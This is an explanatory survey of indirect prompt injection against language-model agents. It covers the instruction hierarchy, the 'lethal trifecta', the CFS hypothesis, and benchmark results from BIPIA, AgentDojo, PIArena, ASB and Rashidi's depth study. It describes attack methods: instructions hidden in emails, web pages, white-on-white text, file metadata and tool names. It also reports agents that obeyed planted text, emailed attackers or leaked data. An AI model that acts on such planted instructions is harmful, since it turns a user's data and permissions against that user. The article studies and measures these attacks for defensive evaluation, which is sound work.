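# When indirect prompt injections succeed: task fit, input format and placement

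## What an indirect prompt injection is and what it needs in order to work

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction an outsider places in content that a language model reads while doing a task for its user. The content may be a web page, an email, a calendar entry or a source code file. The outsider has no access to the model itself, so they leave the instruction where a model is likely to come across it and rely on the model to act on it with the user's data and permissions. Models ignore many such instructions and carry out others.

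For example, a user might ask an email assistant to draft a reply to the newest message in the inbox. The message comes from a stranger and is mostly about ordinary business, but the stranger has added a request for the assistant to include some information from the user's other emails in the reply. Drafting the reply is the user task, and the stranger's request is the injected instruction.

The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from *Not what you've signed up for*, in which Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the attack and tried it on working products. The broader term, "prompt injection", dates from 2022. Earlier writers had assumed that the attacker was the user, such as someone who gives a translation service a command instead of text to translate. Greshake and colleagues considered attacks by someone other than the user. They argued that the line between data and instructions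 blurs once an application fetches documents for its model. They listed several routes for planted text: a page that a search will retrieve, an email sent straight to an assistant, a passage that the user copies from a website into a chat, and an image. In one of their tests, text that visitors to a web page could not see still affected Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that the attack could work on a product in public use but did not measure how often it would.

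People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety training. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for model makers, when it also puts at risk the users of any application that gives a model tools.

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. It receives a conversation as a single sequence, even when the conversation involves several parties. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run openly available models, the application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template, a formatting recipe that comes with the model, then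 joins the messages in order, often with control tokens that mark where a message begins or ends and which role it belongs to.

For the email assistant, the sequence starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's request comes next, followed by the model's call to the mail tool and the tool output, which is the stranger's email. The email is labeled "tool" but is otherwise just more text in the same sequence.

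A role label works only as far as training has taught the model to react to it, and what one model has learned does not carry over to another. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models, both built on Mistral-7B, that mark the user's turn differently and would each perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a developer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

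Attention is the part of the computation that relates tokens to one another. When the model computes the next token, it assigns weights to earlier tokens, and those with more weight contribute more to the result. In an ordinary model, the calculation includes the stranger's email, and no rule excludes a token because of the role of the message it appears in.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed that problem by sending the database engine the command and the data separately, so the engine cannot interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no place for such a partition because they only predict the next token. In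 his view, training a model to prefer instructions over data that resembles instructions adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old class of security flaw in which an outsider gets a privileged program to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a complete fix.

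His argument is about guarantees, so labels may still have a large effect in practice. A well-trained model may disregard the stranger's request nearly every time, but its response is probabilistic, so the same email can fail on one run and succeed on the next. The label also does not determine how the model internally represents the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) defines a token's role by the tags around it and then measures whether the model's internal representation of who is speaking matches that role.

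### The agent's loop and the instruction hierarchy

An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools such as email, a browser or a command line. OpenAI (2025) describes this loop in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. A system or developer message lists the available tools and explains how to call them. The model writes a message to one of the tools. The application runs the tool, appends the response as a new message with the tool role, and calls the model again on the longer sequence of messages. The loop repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

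In the email example, the model first calls the tool that reads mail, which adds the stranger's text to the sequence. On the next pass, the model may write a plain draft or search the user's other emails. If it searches, the results also join the sequence, and the model can then use the private information in its reply.

The instruction hierarchy is a trained rule for choosing between these continuations. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with the full rights of the operating system. They proposed training models to rank system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is aligned with the higher ones, meaning that it serves the same goals. For example, a line on a web page telling readers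 where to click for a basketball score is aligned when an agent is looking for that score. An instruction is misaligned if it conflicts with the higher ones or is unrelated to them. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

Wallace and colleagues rejected training a model never to obey lower-ranked instructions as a general policy, because it would stop the injections but badly damage the model's ability to follow instructions. For web browsing and other tools, however, they assumed for simplicity that every instruction in the tool's output is misaligned. They trained the model on browsing examples to give the answer it would have given without the planted text.

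OpenAI's later documents keep the ranking but word the rule slightly differently. In the documentation for harmony, a chat format that OpenAI publishes, the role labels also set the order of priority. The Model Spec gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated authority to them. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says that a model should follow lower-priority instructions only when they do not conflict with higher-priority constraints, and should ignore malicious instructions in tool output.

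The wording matters in the case of the stranger's email. Its request to add something to the reply does not openly contradict the user, who asked for a reply without specifying its contents. If tool output has no authority, the model can dismiss the request immediately. But if the test is whether an instruction is malicious or conflicts with what the user wants, the model has to work out that the user would object, and it may get this wrong.

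The judgement is harder when the user has told the assistant to follow instructions from an outside source. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a page of the company's internal wiki, which an attacker has altered. The user has given the page some authority, so the assistant cannot dismiss it as data. Under the Spec, the assistant should notice that turning off two-factor authentication is a strange thing for an IT department to ask, and check with the user before acting. In another example, the user pastes an article containing a stray instruction into the chat. The planted text then arrives labelled as a user message, but the label records only which channel delivered the text, not who wrote it.

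All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that production models fall short of it, in part because no training process can cover every situation that arises in use.

### Conditions on the system

A model can obey an injected instruction without causing harm. Even when the email assistant does what the stranger wants, the user loses something only if the assistant can read the other emails and get their contents to the stranger. Willison calls the dangerous combination of capabilities the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data.

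An email assistant has all of them almost by definition. The inbox is private, anyone who knows the address can put text into it, and replies go out to the people who wrote. Users can also create this combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, and sometimes a single tool provides all of it. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for agents. It could read public issue reports that an attacker might have filed, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could leak the private material.

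He lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which this kind of data theft had worked. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. After such a fix, the model may still follow planted instructions, but it can't send data out by that route.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, and other harms can occur without all of its conditions. Greshake and colleagues also listed fraud, denial of service and manipulated content. For example, a planted instruction that slants the summary of a web page misleads the user even when the model holds no private data and cannot send anything. More importantly, the trifecta does not predict whether a model will follow an injected instruction. Under identical system conditions, the same assistant may carry out one stranger's request and ignore another's.

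### Conditions on the text: context, format and salience

Fogel and Lisichkin (2025), of the security vendor Pillar Security, proposed an explanation for that difference in *Anatomy of an Indirect Prompt Injection*. They call it the CFS model, for context, format and salience, and claim that an injected instruction with all three is far more likely to succeed.

Context, or "contextual understanding", means that the injected text reflects a deep understanding of the system's tasks, goals and tools. Fogel and Lisichkin divide it into task recognition (the instruction relates directly to the model's main objective at that moment), expected actions (the attacker anticipates the operations in the workflow) and tool capabilities (the instruction exploits tools that the model has). The request in the email fits the context well because it concerns the reply that the assistant is about to write,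 and the assistant can both read the inbox and send mail. Task fit is a useful name for how closely the injected instruction matches the user task, the available tools and the expected next action.

"Format awareness" means that the planted text looks as though it belongs in the kind of content the system processes. It has two parts. Format recognition means following the conventions of the medium, such as an email, a code comment, HTML or JSON. Task integration means that the text could pass for a reasonable extension of the instructions or annotations the model expects, even if it describes how to process the data and isn't part of the data itself. In Fogel and Lisichkin's version of the email, a harmless question about refreshments at a meeting comes first, and the extra request after it resembles a note on how to handle the message.

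"Instruction salience" is the degree to which the injected instruction captures and directs the model's attention. Fogel and Lisichkin use "attention" in its everyday sense and measured no attention weights. They list three factors in salience, which are strategic placement, directive authority (authoritative, imperative language that suits the model's current role) and clarity and specificity (unambiguous actions and goals). They claim that injections at the beginning or end of a prompt tend to succeed more often than injections in the middle, which an experiment can test directly. The request in their email comes at the end, uses the imperative and specifies exactly what the reply should contain.

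The evidence for the CFS model is a handful of examples. One is the email, which Fogel and Lisichkin present as a message from one of them to the other. Another is a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which comments in a source file led a coding agent to leak secret keys through a diagram. Fogel and Lisichkin also crawled public web pages for planted instructions and judged that very few would succeed against a well-configured system. They explain why each text should work or fail, but they report no success rates and no trials that repeat the same instruction with one property changed. An explanation built this way can fit every known success and still be wrong about the cause. A vendor also has a commercial interest in the threat. The CFS model is therefore best treated as a fairly specific hypothesis.

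A proper test would keep the agent, the user task and the attacker's goal fixed and vary one component at a time. This is difficult because the components overlap. Fogel and Lisichkin put task integration under format and task recognition under context, but the two are hard to tell apart. Directive authority also depends on context, because it depends on the model's current role. Format and salience may work against each other, since a sentence that blends into an email probably stands out less.

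Fogel and Lisichkin's claim about placement is also ambiguous. They state it for the prompt, but their examples, the end of an email and the top of a source file, are positions inside a document. If the email is the newest tool output, its end is also near the end of the whole prompt. But the top of the source file is not near the beginning of the whole prompt, because the system prompt and the user's request come before it.

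## How benchmarks measure whether an injection succeeded

The usual score for an injection is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the system carries out the attacker's goal. One figure covers several events. In the email example, the assistant has to open the stranger's message, start doing what it asks, and then get the right information into a reply that goes to the right person. If any of these fails, the attacker gets nothing. The probability of success is therefore a product:

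P(success) = P(read) × P(acts on it, given read) × P(completes the goal, given acting)

This holds for any injection, provided that the attacker's goal never comes about by itself.

Suppose three assistants each have an ASR of 10%. Assistant A opens the stranger's email in only 10% of trials but follows every instruction in it. Assistant B always opens the email but ignores the request in 90% of trials. Assistant C always opens the email and tries to comply, but in 90% of trials it searches the wrong folder or leaves the information out of the reply. Only B has any resistance to injection. An attacker can get past A by sending more emails, and C may become more dangerous once a more capable model replaces the current one.

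The conditional ASR is the ASR divided by P(read), so it counts only the trials in which the model read the injected instruction. It is 100% for A but 10% for both B and C. To tell B from C, a researcher has to check the replies and tool calls to see whether the model began the attacker's task.

### Benchmarks that put the document in the prompt

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases with a rule for scoring them. The simplest prompt injection benchmarks put the untrusted document directly in the prompt, so the model always reads it (P(read) = 1) and the attack success rate (ASR) is already conditional on the document being read.

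*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the attack and uses that definition to build a benchmark called Open-Prompt-Injection. In the paper's terms, a task consists of an instruction and data. The user's task is the target task and the attacker's is the injected task. The application sends the model the target instruction followed by the target data, and the attacker can change only the data. The attack succeeds if the model accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task. In the paper's example, an employer's system asks whether a job applicant has three years of experience with a programming library, and the applicant adds a line to the résumé to make the model answer yes.

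"Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses" tested five attacks on ten models with seven tasks, and the strongest attack combined the other four. It defines a prompt injection as an attack that makes the model do the injected task instead of the user's task, so a researcher can score an attack by checking the output against the injected task. However, the word "instead" excludes attacks that add to the user's task, such as an email from a stranger who wants the assistant to write the user's reply and add something to it.

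*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark designed specifically for indirect injections. Its five applications are answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising news. It has 250 attacker goals, with five instructions for each of 30 types of attack on text and 20 on code. Yi and colleagues inserted the instructions at the beginning, middle and end of the document, which gave 86,250 test prompts. They scored the replies with fixed rules, a program that detects the reply's language, and a language model acting as judge.

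Yi and colleagues tested 25 models available at the time. The average ASR was 11.8%, ranging from 5.3% for ChatGLM-6B to 31.0% for GPT-4. More capable models were generally more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.64 between ASR and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a crowdsourced ranking of chat models. Yi and colleagues suggest that better models follow instructions more effectively, including the planted ones. That explanation could apply to acting, to completing, or to both, and the ASR doesn't distinguish between them. The correlation disappeared on the code tasks. Yi and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena doesn't specifically measure coding ability, and that GPT-4 recognised some of the malicious code.

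### Benchmarks that simulate a workplace

InjecAgent (Zhan and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with tools on 1,054 cases. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these as simulated single turns, in which the model receives one piece of tool output that already contains the attack. The model doesn't have to find the document or plan a series of steps, so P(read) is again 1.

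AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, runs the whole task and lets the agent choose its own tool calls. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, for a total of 629 cases. In the workspace, for instance, the user might ask how many appointments there are today while the attacker wants a security code from the inbox.

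Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls it needs, and the software inserts the injected text only in the output of those tools. An agent that approaches the task as expected will therefore read the text. A weak agent may never call those tools, so the attack fails at the first factor in the equation.

Two programs score each case. One checks whether the agent solved the user task, using its answer and the state of the simulated accounts before and after the run. The other checks whether the agent met the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too. The drawback is that somebody has to write the checks by hand for every task.

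In the first results, GPT-4o solved 69% of the user tasks when there was no attack and had an ASR of 47.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 78% and had an ASR of 33.9%. Command R+ and Claude 3 Opus had lower ASRs, at 1.0% and 11.3%, but probably for different reasons. Command R+ solved only 25% of the user tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail at the attacker's goal even when the injection works, which would make Command R+ a case of assistant C. Claude 3 Opus solved 67% of the user tasks, so lack of ability is a less likely explanation for its low ASR. Checking the user task separately makes this comparison possible, but it gives only indirect evidence about why an attack failed.

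One of the travel goals shows the same problem within a single model. It requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the ASR for this goal was 0%, but it often did one of them. Booking the hotel would harm the user even if the agent never sent the email.

Recent runs of these benchmarks have mostly used old or small models. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 42% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, close to the original figure. It also reports 29% for Llama 3.1 8B on InjecAgent and 44% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Open-Prompt-Injection. These runs were baselines for testing defences and do not show how well the newest commercial models resist the same attacks.

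### Evaluations from 2026

Geng and colleagues' own platform, PIArena, lets researchers combine attacks, defences and datasets. A trial contains a user's instruction, a context such as an article or a set of search results, and an injected task. The attacker wants to insert a phishing link, promote a product, falsely tell the user that their access has run out, or fake a system failure. Earlier benchmarks often used requests unrelated to the document, such as asking for the longest river in the world. For PIArena, a language model wrote each injected task to suit the instruction and the context. Another model judges whether the reply completes the injected task.

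Geng and colleagues tested several newer models on questions about short passages, using an injected task with no added persuasion. The ASR was 92% for GPT-4o, 83% for Gemini 3 Pro, 70% for GPT-5 and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

These rates are much higher than AgentDojo's, but the trials are also easier for the attacker. The model always reads the injected text, and it can complete the attacker's goal by writing a sentence or two, without tool calls that could fail. The ASR on PIArena is therefore close to the middle factor in the equation, the probability that the model acts on what it has read. GPT-5 also answered the user's question correctly in 81% of the attacked trials. Since the attack succeeded in 70%, GPT-5 must have completed both tasks in at least half of the trials. A test that required the injected task to replace the user's would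 have missed many of these successes.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, set out to learn which properties of a trial matter most. They varied the application, the attacker's task and the wording that introduces it, and ran every combination:

- The 37 target tasks include 30 system prompts from custom chatbots that people had built on OpenAI's platform. The remaining seven are the laboratory tasks from Open-Prompt-Injection.
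- Of the 185 injected tasks, 86 comply with the usage policies of model makers, such as a request for sentiment analysis. The other 99 violate them, for example by asking for help with fraud.
- The 21 attack instructions are the texts that try to make the model switch to the injected task. Five are simple ones from earlier research, and 16 are complex, mostly elaborate texts in the style of jailbreaks.

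A trial counted as a success if the reply was relevant to the injected task and not a refusal. The average attack success rate (ASR) over three models (Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o-mini) was as follows.

| Application and attack instruction | Compliant injected task | Non-compliant injected task |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world application, simple instruction | 62.3% | 17.4% |
| Real-world application, complex instruction | 42.7% | 11.2% |
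| Laboratory task, simple instruction | 36.8% | 9.6% |
| Laboratory task, complex instruction | 18.0% | 4.7% |

The content of the injected task made the largest difference. In every row, the rate for compliant tasks is nearly four times the rate for non-compliant ones. Real-world applications had about twice the ASR of laboratory tasks, and simple instructions had 1.5 to 2 times the ASR of complex ones. Cui and colleagues later repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini. Its average ASR was 24.2%, and all of these differences were in the same direction.

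The low success rates for non-compliant tasks are weak evidence of resistance to injection, because a model that refuses to help with fraud will refuse whether the request comes from its user or from a web page. To distinguish resistance to injection from refusal of the task itself, an experimenter would need to know how often the model obeys the same request from its user, and some studies of roles correct for this. The problem is much smaller for compliant tasks, which a model would normally carry out for its user. A developer who tests an application only with harmful requests could therefore conclude that it is safe when an outsider can still redirect it to any harmless task, including one that ruins the output.

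The difference between applications is also less general than it looks. Cui and colleagues used only seven laboratory tasks, with one user input each, and several of the tasks allow only a fixed label as an answer. Llama 3 had an average ASR of 6% as a spam detector and 63% as a virtual girlfriend with no set topic. The applications are "real-world" in that people wrote the prompts for actual use, but Cui and colleagues attacked copies and left out tools. Their judge agreed with human labels on 92% of a test sample. Its 8% error rate matters little for an ASR of 62%, but it is larger than the lowest ASR in the table.

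### Fixed wording

Most benchmarks use a few fixed templates for the injected text and change only the attacker's goal, so the result depends heavily on the template. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four templates on GPT-4o with the same user tasks and attacker goals. Three had attack success rates between 3.7% and 5.7%, while the fourth, which they had written themselves, reached 57.7%.

Once researchers have published a benchmark, developers can also train models and filters on its attack templates, or on similar text, and the score improves even if new attacks still work. Geng and colleagues' results contain a sign of this. Without a defence, the combined attack from Open-Prompt-Injection, which stacks several well-known tricks, had an average ASR of 72% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 56% for the plain injected task. With PISanitizer, which cleans the context before the model reads it, the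 combined attack did worse than the plain task, at 4% compared with 11%. The familiar tricks had apparently made the injected text easier to find. Cui and colleagues similarly think that complex attack instructions did poorly because safety training already covers them, though they did not test this.

One remedy is an adaptive attack, which changes in response to the defence. In PIArena, an attacking model rewrites the injected text in ten styles and then revises it based on what went wrong. This attack raised the average ASR on Qwen3-4B to 99% without a defence and to 86% with PISanitizer. The search stops at the first version that works, so the 99% is the share of cases in which a persistent attacker eventually finds a working text, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker must also be able to see how the system responds, which someone who plants text on a web page often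 cannot do. Competitions such as the one run by the security company Gray Swan get new wordings from human attackers instead.

### Fixed placement and small samples

A benchmark that always puts the injected text in the same place measures only how well injections work there. Liu and colleagues' attacks all add the injected text after the target data. AgentDojo puts it in prepared slots, and injections near the end of a tool output succeeded most often.

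An effect of placement can also be mistaken for an effect of the task or environment. In BIPIA, the average ASR was 20% for summaries but only 6% to 8% for questions about emails, web pages and tables. Yi and colleagues point out that their question prompts end with the user's question, while their summary prompts end with the document, so the difference may come from what comes last in the prompt. In AgentDojo, attacks on the Slack environment succeeded in 92% of cases with GPT-4o. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls a large part of the tool output there.

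Measured success rates also have sampling error. For n independent trials with a success rate p, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n). For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with p = 0.477 and n = 629, this gives about 4 percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the trials aren't fully independent. Each attacker goal in the workspace environment is paired with all 40 user tasks, so one goal that happens to work well against a model has a considerable effect on the total.

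Results for parts of a benchmark are much less certain. The 0% for the hotel booking comes from 20 cases. If the true rate were 10% and the cases were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no successes.

### Changing the names in the test

A benchmark's designers also choose what to call the tools, how to describe them and how to present the task. These choices don't change the attack, but the model reads the names and descriptions before it acts. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices affect the score, using 28,904 runs on three benchmarks. They changed the names or descriptions of tools, kept the harmful action and the scoring rule fixed, and subtracted the original ASR from the new one.

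In Agent Security Bench (ASB), the agent has access to a malicious tool, and the injected instruction is to use it. Many of these tools have names that reveal their purpose, such as "DNSPoisoning". When Karamchandani and colleagues replaced these with neutral names, such as "DNSConfiguration", the attack success rate rose from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The increase is clear for both models, although the 95% interval for GPT-5-mini is wide (4 to 19 points) because there are only 36 malicious tools.

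MCPTox puts the malicious instruction in a tool's description and mostly gives the tool a neutral name. Another experiment used threatening names instead, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 32.0% to 21.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 9.0% to 4.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two identical sets of prompts, run to check for random variation, gave results about 2 percentage points apart for GPT-5-mini.

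The evidence is mixed on whether a word like "poisoning" lowers ASR by warning the model. In another test on MCPTox, Karamchandani and colleagues used neutral names that matched the threatening ones in length, capitalisation and number of tokens. These alone lowered GPT-5-mini's ASR by 8.5 of the original 11 points, so most of the drop did not require a threatening word. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the matched names had almost no effect. In ASB, a new name may also change what the tool seems to be for. An agent with a network problem has a reason to call a tool named "DNSConfiguration". Karamchandani and colleagues planned a stricter control for this but did not run it. Only 10 of the 30 suitable names had passed a blind check that they still described the same function.

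AgentDojo has no malicious tools, and its injections are designed to make the agent misuse ordinary ones. Karamchandani and colleagues therefore gave a threatening name and description to a tool that the attack needs. The attack success rate (ASR) went from 22.7% to 22.2%, with a 95% interval for the change from −3.7 to +2.5 points. They ran this test only on GPT-4o-mini, the most recent OpenAI model that AgentDojo's software supported without changes, so the result doesn't show whether the stability comes from the benchmark or the model. The test also changed only the tool's name and description, while AgentDojo's scores depend a great deal on the wording of the injection.

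ASB counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the malicious tool, even if the agent also refuses the request. By that rule, GPT-5-mini's ASR with the original tool names was 47.6%. The 36.7% above comes from a stricter rule that excludes any run with a refusal. The agent behaved identically under both rules, yet the 11-point difference is about as large as the effect of renaming the tools.

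Whether sensitivity to tool names is a flaw in the test depends on who would choose the names in practice. In ASB's scenario, the attacker supplies the tool and can easily give it a harmless-sounding name, so the higher ASR is the better estimate of the danger. In AgentDojo's scenario, the tools belong to the user's system, and an outsider who sends an email cannot choose their names.

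## Whether the injected text reaches the model, and in what form

An injected instruction has no effect unless the model reads it. If a user asks an email assistant when the next meeting is, the assistant may find the answer in the calendar and never open the email that contains the instruction. If it opens the email, software converts the message to plain text, and the application places that text in the model's input, often with a label or marker around it. The instruction can disappear at any of these steps, or arrive in a form that makes the model more or less likely to act on it.

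### Whether the agent opens the source

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) measured how often an agent reaches the injected instruction. ReAct is a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning about the task and calling a tool. Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios, four for each of five attacker goals: stealing calendar data, redirecting email, stealing files, changing access rights and deleting data. Each scenario has a user task and a planned sequence of three tools that solves it. The tools return prepared text, and in each attacked trial one of them adds the injected instruction to its output. The injection depth is that tool's position in the sequence, so at depth 1 the instruction comes with the first tool output.

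A trial counts as a success if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appears in a tool call that takes an action. Rashidi sorted the failures by counting tool calls. If the agent made fewer calls than the depth, it never reached the instruction. Otherwise, Rashidi assumed that the agent had read the instruction and resisted it. GPT-4o-mini produced these results, with 20 trials at each depth:

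| Depth | Succeeded | Resisted | Never reached | P(read) | Conditional ASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 90% | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 35% | 57% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 35% | 29% | 10% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The ASR in each row is P(read) multiplied by the conditional ASR. It falls from 60% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 2, almost entirely because GPT-4o-mini reached the instruction in 7 trials instead of 18. If the conditional ASR had stayed at 67%, the ASR at depth 2 would have been 23%. Between depths 2 and 3, P(read) doesn't change, but a lower conditional ASR halves the ASR to 10%, a difference of two successes.

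The evidence that GPT-4o-mini resists late instructions better is weak, because the conditional ASR at depth 3 rests on seven trials. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.18 for 2 successes in 7 versus 12 in 18, so chance could easily explain the difference. Rashidi suggests that harmless output from earlier tools makes a late instruction easier to dismiss, but acknowledges that the scenarios in which an agent gets that far may differ from the rest.

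Depth seems to matter mainly because it affects whether the agent needs the source that contains the instruction. In one scenario, the user asks what meetings are scheduled for the week, and the planned tools are the calendar, the contact list and the notes. The calendar alone can answer the question. At depth 1, GPT-4o-mini read the instruction along with the schedule and emailed the attacker. At depth 2, the instruction was in the contact list, which the model never opened because it answered as soon as it had seen the calendar. File tasks are different because an agent has to search for a file before reading it, and there the attack succeeded in 3 of 4 trials at depth 2, compared with 2 of 4 at depth 1.

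The tasks need only three tools, so GPT-4o-mini could reach depths 4 and 5 only by making extra calls, which it did in five trials in total. The zeros in those rows are therefore very weak evidence about agents whose tasks need five tools.

A software bug also kept the injected instruction out of the tool output in five combinations of scenario and depth. Rashidi counts these as cases where the agent never reached the instruction. The bug affected tools that take actions, which appear only at depths 2 and 3 in the planned sequences, so the true P(read) at those depths may be somewhat higher than 35%.

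Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool output, because 12 of the 18 successes occurred at depth 1. That share depends on the tasks, many of which GPT-4o-mini could solve with one call. It would be lower for an agent that routinely reads several files, and an attacker who knew about the cleaning could put the injection in a later source.

The paper contradicts itself on whether a limit on the agent's turns helps. According to the abstract, the ASR is stable for limits of three, five and seven turns, but the figure that summarises the design gives 10% for three turns. The results tables agree with the abstract, with an ASR at depth 1 of 60% for three and five turns and 65% for seven. GPT-4o-mini usually finished before reaching even the lowest limit.

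Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0% at every depth. At depth 1, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 trials and answered without them, so the injected instruction never reached it. It called at least one tool in the other 11 and followed the instruction in none of them. It also skipped the tools in 9 of the 20 trials that contained no injection, so the injected text can't explain why it skipped them. Rashidi predicts that Haiku's ASR would move toward GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use its tools every time. The 11 trials with tool calls don't support that prediction, but they are too few to establish strong resistance. If the true ASR when Haiku uses tools were 20%, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no successes in 11 trials.

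Rashidi also tried four wordings of the instruction on GPT-4o-mini at depth 1. Telling the agent that it was now in a different mode had an ASR of 75%, posing as an urgent official notice (the wording used for the results above) had 60%, presenting the extra action as helpful to the user had 55%, and a plain note had 25%. GPT-4o-mini reached the instruction in 18 or 19 of the 20 trials with each wording, so the differences arose after it read the instruction. The conditional ASR ranged from 28% for the plain note to 79% for the change of mode.

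Rashidi reports that none of these differences is statistically significant, but compared each wording only with the official notice. The plain note came closest to significance, at p = 0.054. Rashidi did not test the largest difference, between the change of mode (15 successes) and the plain note (5). Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.004 for it, which is fairly good evidence that wording mattered in this experiment, even after allowing for the six possible comparisons. However, each style had only one template, so the result may depend on those particular texts.

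### Whether a search returns the passage

Many applications select the text that the model reads. They split documents into passages in advance, search the passages for each question and add the best matches to the prompt. An injected instruction then reaches the model only if the passage containing it is among those matches.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for injections in social media and other web content, includes a retrieval step. Its software cuts pages into passages of fixed size and ranks the passages by comparing both their words and numerical representations of their meaning with the query. The model receives the top 3, 5 or 10 passages, so an instruction in a passage ranked eleventh or lower never reaches it. If the cut separates the instruction from the rest of the page, the instruction's own passage has to match the query, even if the page as a whole is relevant.

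Retrieval therefore makes P(read) depend on the subject of the injected text. A passage about the user's question is more likely to be retrieved, and it may also look more relevant to the task once the model reads it. Benchmarks that put the document directly in the prompt skip the retrieval step, so their ASRs will be too high for an attacker who can't predict the query, but roughly right for one who can.

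### What text extraction keeps

An application usually extracts a document's text before passing it to the model, and the result can differ from what a person sees. On a web page, the text sits between HTML tags, and separate style rules set its colour, size and position. A browser applies those rules when it draws the page, but a simple extractor only removes the tags, so white text on a white background comes out like any other text. *ExpShield* (2024), which proposes using invisible text to protect web pages from unauthorised crawling, relies on this behaviour. Beautiful Soup, a popular tool for parsing web pages, keeps text even when a style rule hides it in the browser.

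A simple text extractor leaves out HTML comments and alt text because neither is ordinary text between tags. A comment is a note in the page's source code that browsers never display, and alt text is a description of an image, stored inside the image's tag.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) tested whether injected text reaches a model, using a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions telling AI assistants to do things such as run a command, email configuration files to an outside address or tell the user that the service was free. The instructions in an HTML comment and in alt text never reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text: a block hidden by the style rules, white text on white, text in a one-pixel element, and a visible note addressed to AI assistants. Saxton then asked about the bins through three routes, including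 a research agent that could run commands and send email. On each route, the assistant answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them.

All six attacks failed, but only four tested the model. The test was informal, with one page and one person's home system, so three refusals are little evidence of how often that system would refuse. The extraction result is more reliable because the same extractor will normally treat the same page the same way every time. It may not hold for other extractors or file types.

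*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined this much more thoroughly for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Li put unique marker strings in the many places where such files can store text, ran ten widely used extractors and searched their output for the markers. In 19 places, at least one extractor kept text that a person would not see in the normal view, and in 12, at least one dropped text that a person would see. Every extractor's output differed from the normal view in at least one place.

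PowerPoint extractors mostly erred by including invisible text. Microsoft's markitdown returned text from nine invisible places, including hidden slides, speaker notes, text positioned outside the slide, and alt text. Alt text never reached the model in Saxton's test, but it would reach a model that reads slides through markitdown. Word extractors mostly erred by omitting visible text. Two of them left out text from six visible places, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes, so a human reader might see an instruction in a footer that the model never receives.

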